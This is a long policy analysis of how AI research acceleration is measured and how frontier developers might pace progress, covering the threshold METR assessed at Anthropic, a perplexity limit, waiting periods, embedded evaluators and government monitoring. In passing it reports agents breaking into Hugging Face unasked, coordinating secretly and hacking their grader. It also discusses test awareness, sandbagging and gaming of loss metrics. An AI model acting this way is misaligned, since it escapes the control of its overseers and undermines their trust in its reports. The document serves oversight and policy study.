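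Counting output doesn't rely on memory, but it can also mislead. Anthropic says its figure of eight times as much code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred a gain of more than twofold from this figure, but that was his personal view, and others at METR disagreed.

Even if the twelvefold gain were real, outsiders could not tell from it how fast AI is improving. In the simple Redwood Research formula discussed earlier, researchers who work 12 times as fast make AI progress about 1.7, 2.9 or 4.1 times as fast, depending on how much research depends on people instead of experiments. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain, so a twelvefold gain would fall well short of that.

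Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, takes the figure more seriously. Cotra starts from the measured doubling and works backwards to the productivity gain it would require:

1. Part of AI progress comes from growing training compute, which has not sped up. To double the overall pace, better methods therefore have to arrive more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to three times. To allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses two to three times.
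2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If both matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' output has to rise by the square of this figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the gain needed might be about ten times.

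Ten is close to the 12 that staff report. This gives the self-reports some support, since the 10 comes from benchmarks and the 12 from people's impressions. But the calculation assumes that AI caused nearly all of the doubling, which is one of the things the self-reports are supposed to help establish. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, or if much of it had causes other than AI, the gain required is far smaller. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

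The trend in the self-reports may be more informative than their level. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a rise from 6 to 12 in a few months means AI's help really doubled. Anthropic could learn more by asking a random sample of staff the same carefully worded question every month.

### What Anthropic measures itself

Anthropic's main measure from September 2026, described earlier, is the share of research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the September measures relies on how productive staff say they feel.

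That figure is a poor measure of speed. If shares of work correspond to shares of time, and Claude did its 26% instantly but helped with nothing else, the rest would still take 74% of the original total time, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead, which the 26% doesn't count. But the share is a better guide than a capability index to how much of the research people still direct.

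Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extends the trend, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it fully by the end of that year. With so few data points, such projections depend heavily on the type of curve chosen. A straight line through the figures for February and August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through them reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last parts of the job are much harder to automate than the first.

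Anthropic's other two measures cover how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. In the week it sampled, about 6% of its compute went to safety research. One week is a small sample, and safety research may need fewer chips per researcher than capabilities research does. Tracking the share over time would be more useful. If AI were automating capabilities research while the share for safety stayed at 6% or fell, outsiders would have reason to ask whether safety work could keep up.

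*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposes a broader set of 14 metrics. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. This should rise if AI is replacing researchers, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they spend less time writing code and more time checking what agents have written, automation has changed their jobs even if benchmark scores haven't changed. Chan and colleagues also want companies to count incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them. A low count could mean that such incidents are rare or that they go undetected, so it is hard to interpret without some test of how well the monitoring works.

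Several of the metrics are meant to reveal an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by creating more AI work to check and leaving people less time to understand each piece. For example, if a team that used to read all its code now produces eight times as much, but spends the same time reading at the same speed, it reads only an eighth of the code. AI reviewers can read the rest, but then the company needs evidence that the reviewers are reliable and would report misbehaviour by other AI systems.

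METR's two questions were about speed, so it could find that the pace of progress had doubled without learning whether oversight had kept up. For safety, the oversight gap may matter more. A company that doubles its pace and can still check what its agents do is in a better position than one that speeds up by 50% and no longer can. The gap is harder to measure than speed, though, because there is no agreed standard for how much oversight is enough.

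### Had Anthropic met its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold requires that progress be, or be about to become, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI gave significant help, with automation as a plausible cause. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra read it alongside the policy and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

The part about causes is easier to accept than the part about speed. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and METR thinks automation probably caused most of it. On speed, METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well below it. Its comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also be slower than the fastest sustained period the policy refers to. A higher baseline would lower the ratio, possibly to well under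 two. The policy also covers AI capabilities overall, while METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but someone could accept all of METR's results and still disagree with it.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, although Anthropic had denied in its August report that they had.

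Anthropic's own position changed within days. In early November, it warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met it. Anthropic said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and not on what it had observed from current models.

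As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet seen. This is sensible for an early warning, because a company that waited for a statistically clear doubling would act late. But it makes the decision hard to check, because outsiders would need to see Anthropic's internal forecasts as well as its measurements. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy.

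METR says the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later, about as long as METR's time horizon has recently taken to double. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the stronger safeguards described earlier, but it does not by itself require a delay.

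## Could companies agree on limits tied to a measure of progress?

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training connected to the internet through a fault in the company's network filters. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, resumed training 11 days later, and has since said that the pause made it less competitive, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). A limit that applied to every developer would reduce this disadvantage. Company leaders proposed several such limits in autumn 2026, and disagreed mostly about what to measure.

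### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under what he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google backed the call the same day.

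Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

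That is one person's guess, and the incident alone is as much a reason to isolate agents better as to slow progress. It supports slowing only if capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to contain them, so Amodei's second reason depends on his first.

The case for pacing also depends on what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause offered no good use for it. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

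Anthropic's own delay suggests how a company might use the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that while Anthropic postponed its next large pretraining run from November to January, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Most of this is security work, where adding people and time fairly reliably produces results. Alignment research is less predictable, and nobody knows how much progress a year would produce.

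### Three steps and a speed limit

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
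2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step does not specify what the limits should be. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, so that self-improvement never becomes fully recursive, and would slow frontier development more generally.

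The speed limit in the proposed law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. The 14-day wait applies to research meant to make future models more capable and exempts work on alignment, safety and security, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

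The wait sets a company's research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 67.5 days with the new model, so it loses about three weeks. In a 14-day wait, it loses three and a half days. But if research with the new model were ten times as fast as with the old one, the company would lose 81 days in a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only a little, but would greatly slow the runaway process that Amodei wants it to prevent. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four models a year could each help to build the next.

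Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check any of this. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and nobody outside the company saw the original November date for its postponed training run. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since the company also mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a good objection to voluntary waits, but it also supports Amodei's first step, because an evaluator inside the company could see both the calendar and the computing logs.

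### Pachocki's limit on log-perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting how good a model may be, whereas a waiting period limits how soon a company may use it. On 22 November he published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and suggested log-perplexity as a common yardstick.

Pachocki regards pretraining as the stage that creates a model's intelligence, and later training as a way of drawing out particular abilities. As the error fell, new abilities appeared:

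| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Unknown |

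Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which level, and Pachocki thinks nobody knows what will appear at the next one either. At a loss of 0.69, a model would give the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 50%. That is only slightly better than today's 47%, but he expects further transformative abilities at that level, possibly ones nobody is testing for. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's methods of checking alignment to work less well.

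Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers would define "well enough" in advance as a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit and milestone.

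Tying the limit to a milestone discourages wasted time better than a fixed delay does. A company could do nothing for 90 days and then carry on, but with a milestone it would stay at the limit if it did no work on monitoring. The weakness is that it is hard to tell when someone has reached the milestone, because a new monitoring method might work on every known kind of misbehaviour and still miss one that appears at 0.69. Pachocki named no one to judge this, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date.

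Companies may not have long to agree on limits. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70.

The urgency comes partly from AI's growing role in research. OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its models' loss in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, but AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki has watched models suddenly start solving open problems in mathematics, and he finds it conceivable that they could produce a similar surge of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to keep pace.

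He concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it misses gains made after pretraining, and that nobody knows its lowest possible value.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

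The most serious is the third of the weaknesses that Pachocki conceded. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
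| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At the 15.5 points a year by which Anthropic's models used to improve on the index, that is about 17 months of progress. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. (Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.9.)

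Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. Reinforcement learning improved the later models without changing how well they predicted text, so someone who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

Loss can also exaggerate a change in the pace of progress. METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, while growth in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up nearly as much. So a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability, which makes it hard to choose a limit in advance.

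Kaplan's second point is an application of Goodhart's law. Companies usually want to score well on a test, but under a limit they would want to score badly. They would lose almost no money by making loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly for some other objective, or give the model little training on text in the test's format. After reinforcement learning, the finished product could be just as good. To lower its score on an index of useful abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than these changes to training.

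*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company that builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. Any auditor would notice this trick. Cases are harder to judge when a company has an honest reason for a change that also raises its loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

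The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own scoring procedure. A flaw in even one of these procedures can teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake, and heavier training makes that worse.

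As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of an automated test for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, with the smallest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, with the largest, at 2.67. The trend fits the argument but is weak support for it. There are only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which a limit would change.

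### What can be said for limiting loss?

The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan's comparison rules out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. He wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and listed the gap himself.

Stopping GPT-4.5 before o3 also makes some sense if potential is what matters. A limit on base models is meant to restrict what developers could later draw out of them. OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3, and a reasoning model built on it would probably have been stronger than o3.

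A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, while an index such as the ECI requires a finished model, which may already be dangerous or worth stealing. Benchmarks saturate and miss abilities that nobody thought to test, and a company that wanted to stay under a limit would have little reason to check whether its model was sandbagging.

There is also a safety argument against strong base models. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that developers can also build monitors from the stronger base models, and that holding back pretraining while reinforcement learning advances rapidly would be the greater risk. Neither company has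 published evidence that settles which kind of training is more dangerous for a given gain in ability.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, have no stake in either company's measure. They conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing progress. They think a company may already be able to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, and that such a system could then probably build still smarter AI despite the limit. But this gap is a reason to add other limits, and a first agreement might make those easier to reach.

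Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, the progress that builds up behind a limit. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using fully. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a company that obeyed the limit for a year could train with six times its former effective compute on the same chips as soon as the limit ended. Thieves could also give the unused methods to someone who had never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay is worth having, and would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

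Loss seems most useful as a warning. A large fall shows that the next stage of training will start from a more capable model, which is a good reason to test more carefully, but the lack of a fall shows very little.

### Other quantities to limit

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but companies would find it harder to agree on them. Each has a margin of error, and even METR, with its access to Anthropic's records, found the last one hard to estimate.

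Training compute used to be the obvious thing to limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says it suited regulators because large pretraining runs needed so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders could see who was planning one, and because the size of a run roughly predicted the model's capability. Both advantages have weakened. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in one run.

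Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how a company divides its computing power instead. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Companies would log the chips, user, model and purpose of every job, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen found that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but they estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

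Their limit doesn't require measuring intelligence, so companies would have no reason to make models look worse. But it does require companies to separate capabilities research from other research, as Anthropic now does for itself during its 14-day waits. A company could also undo the limit quickly by moving its chips back.

### A test that gives the same answer everywhere

Any limit on what models can do needs a test on which the same score means the same thing at every company. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which other developers can't normally see. Microsoft showed that sharing is possible when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because both companies divide text into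 the same tokens.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies using different tokens report the error per byte of text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a test set for all companies to use. It would have to contain more than code, or a model trained mostly on prose could look weaker than it was.

Contamination would be less of a problem than usual, because a company that trained on the test text would lower its own loss and reach the limit sooner. Companies would instead be tempted to understate their progress, and a shared test set would not prevent that.

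### Evaluators inside the companies

Larsen and colleagues say that auditors would have to read a company's pretraining code and examine its data to check whether the company was making its loss look worse. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Nobody can do these checks from outside the company, and companies will not show their code to competitors.

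The proposed solution is embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, which wants to become an embedded evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they misbehaved much earlier in development. It also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of AI.

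*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that even with access, evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. It suggests that developers state their safety claims precisely and let evaluators try to confirm or refute them in public reports. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six such claims for monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of AI and that they would detect an AI system running without authorisation. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

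This method suits a shared limit quite well, because a company that has accepted the limit needs to know only whether its rivals are keeping to it. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to know how fast progress was, so the assessment lost much of its value when the company redacted the evidence. An evaluator could confirm that a model's loss was above the agreed figure, and that the company hadn't inflated the loss, without publishing the loss or any training method. Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator, so it would help to have more than one and not to let companies choose their own.

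### The White House Accord

Six companies have already made a joint commitment of a kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for four layers of oversight in each company, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

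- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports.

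Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't limit capabilities or the speed of progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later turn into law. These meetings may be the most useful part of the accord, because they give the companies an official place to discuss a shared measure. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could serve the accord's goals. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but didn't sign, although Microsoft is the only company to have published a loss figure directly comparable with OpenAI's.

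### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, since customers then get less or pay more. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly could look like such a restriction. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back the products the subscribers were paying for.

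The suit treats the leaders' public support for slowing down as an agreement. That seems a weak claim if each leader only said what the industry should do, but a signed numerical limit would be much easier to challenge in court. According to the Associated Press, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

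Companies could lower the legal risk by each adopting the same limit separately, since the law is stricter about agreements between companies than about decisions a company makes alone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits that developers could adopt individually. But a company that has made no promise to its rivals can drop the limit whenever it likes, and its rivals know this. A law would solve both problems, because companies would have to obey the limit and wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves. OpenAI's latest proposal gives the government no such role. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, without specifying a figure, a deadline or who would judge compliance.

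### China and open models

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, just as one company can gain no more time by pausing than its lead over its competitors. If American companies were six months ahead and halved their pace, while Chinese companies continued at the old American pace, American AI would make six months of progress in the next year instead of 12, and the lead would be gone by the end of that year.

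Amodei hopes pacing will provide an extra year or two, but Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that he puts the American lead at only six to 12 months. On those figures, pacing by democracies alone would provide a year at most, which is a problem for his argument.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and read published research. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to follow and are likely to slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink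 the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back releases might not shrink it at all.

Even a large lead over China may not persuade American officials to slow AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the worry about China comes less from measurements of AI, which have consistently shown China behind, than from China's strengths in other areas. If so, better tracking of Chinese models would do little to make slowing down acceptable.

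Chinese experts have so far rejected a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said development came first. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred an approach like civil aviation's, with strict safety rules and compulsory incident reporting. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a way to report AI incidents to each other, but they have not yet defined what counts as an incident. This agreement is far from a shared limit. However, Gao's position is closer to a limit on full recursive self-improvement than to a limit on every strong base model.

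Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a shared limit at all. Their compliance would be the easiest to check, since anyone with the test text could measure a published model's loss. But loss reflects little of what later training adds, and once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can add as much reinforcement learning as they like. A developer could publish a base model within the limit, and someone who had never agreed to the limit could make that model much more capable.

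## What can governments do with the information?

Governments can set binding limits on AI development and require companies to disclose figures they would rather keep private, but they need staff who understand those figures. In 2021, Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Clark of Anthropic argued that governments had no systematic way of measuring AI and should build permanent teams to do it.

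### Measuring AI like inflation

Governments already regularly collect figures on inflation and road traffic. For AI, they mostly convened experts when a problem came up, an approach Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

Testing AI systems can prompt developers to improve them, as it did with facial recognition. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades tested commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and other companies and found that it worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM responded by improving its system. The next year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found large differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, because developers keep updating their products and an old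 result may no longer apply.

They also wanted governments to track research, using publications, benchmark scores, computing costs and funding. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for officials who clearly needed the results. Otherwise a government could end up with a measurement office that had little connection to decisions.

| Pilot project suggested in 2021 | Nearest equivalent now |
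|---|---|
| Find out whom AI datasets represent, and fund new data to fill the gaps | Mostly academic audits |
| Compare countries' research using publication data | Stanford's AI Index and the OECD's AI observatory, which both existed in 2021 |
| Hold competitions that show how far a field has advanced | The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held until 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws |
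| Fund better ways of assessing AI | Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software |
| Track the use of AI for particular work tasks | Mainly AI companies' studies of their own users |
| Record harm caused by AI | Incident databases from nonprofits and the OECD, and compulsory reports under some new laws |
| Monitor adoption by industry | Official business surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's |
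| Monitor who controls talent, computing power and data | Mainly Epoch AI and other research groups |

Most of the programme now exists in some form, but about half of it comes from outside government. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that if governments did not act, companies would know far more than officials, and private funders would pay for measurement that served commercial interests. The first prediction has largely come true. The second is only partly right. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, but METR takes no payment for its assessments.

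In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' information, so governments would have studied only what an ordinary customer could buy. That restriction is now outdated, because the most capable models are often unreleased and the best evidence on AI research automation is in company records. Sarma and colleagues argue that companies can track automation far more reliably than outsiders can infer it from indirect signals. They suggest voluntary commitments or government-brokered agreements to share the figures. Anthropic says it published its September measures partly to inform governments, but the company itself chose what to measure.

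### The public monitoring bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has tested many leading models before release. Its access depends on agreements with the developers, so it sees more than a customer does but only what each company is willing to show. It reports its findings to ministers and the developers, and publishes some of them.

In December 2025, the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The institute also tracked safeguards, which few other trend reports do. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute can publish such results, but it cannot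 block a model's release.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It also tests American companies' models by agreement, and it informs federal agencies and the companies. It can test models whose weights anyone can download without an agreement. In September 2025, it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

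The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. It can demand documents from developers and access to their models for testing. A panel of independent scientists can also send it formal alerts about risky models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office's powers mainly cover models on the European market, so it has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

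The *International AI Safety Report* summarises published research for governments and involves no testing. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write it with advice from nominees of over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It makes no policy recommendations. It is probably most useful to countries without their own testing body, which get the same account of the science as the US and British governments. AI was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates between the first and second editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

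The British and American bodies can see some unreleased models but cannot compel anyone to act on what they find. The AI Office can compel developers to act but has less authority over unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues add that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society within a few years. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators in real time, much as financial firms watch markets.

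### Compute thresholds in law

The indicator that current laws rely on most is training compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas testing a model's abilities requires a model to test. Three laws use it to decide which models need extra attention:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
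| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's for large developers, but with 72 hours to report a safety incident |

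None of the three bans a model for exceeding the threshold. Developers mostly have to test, disclose and report, so a badly placed threshold creates extra paperwork for them but doesn't stop them from releasing a product. California's reporting requirement for internal use is unusual because it gives a government some information about models the public has never seen.

The US federal government has twice adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and then abandoned it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that size, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework would have used the same number to decide which models' weights needed export controls. The government withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

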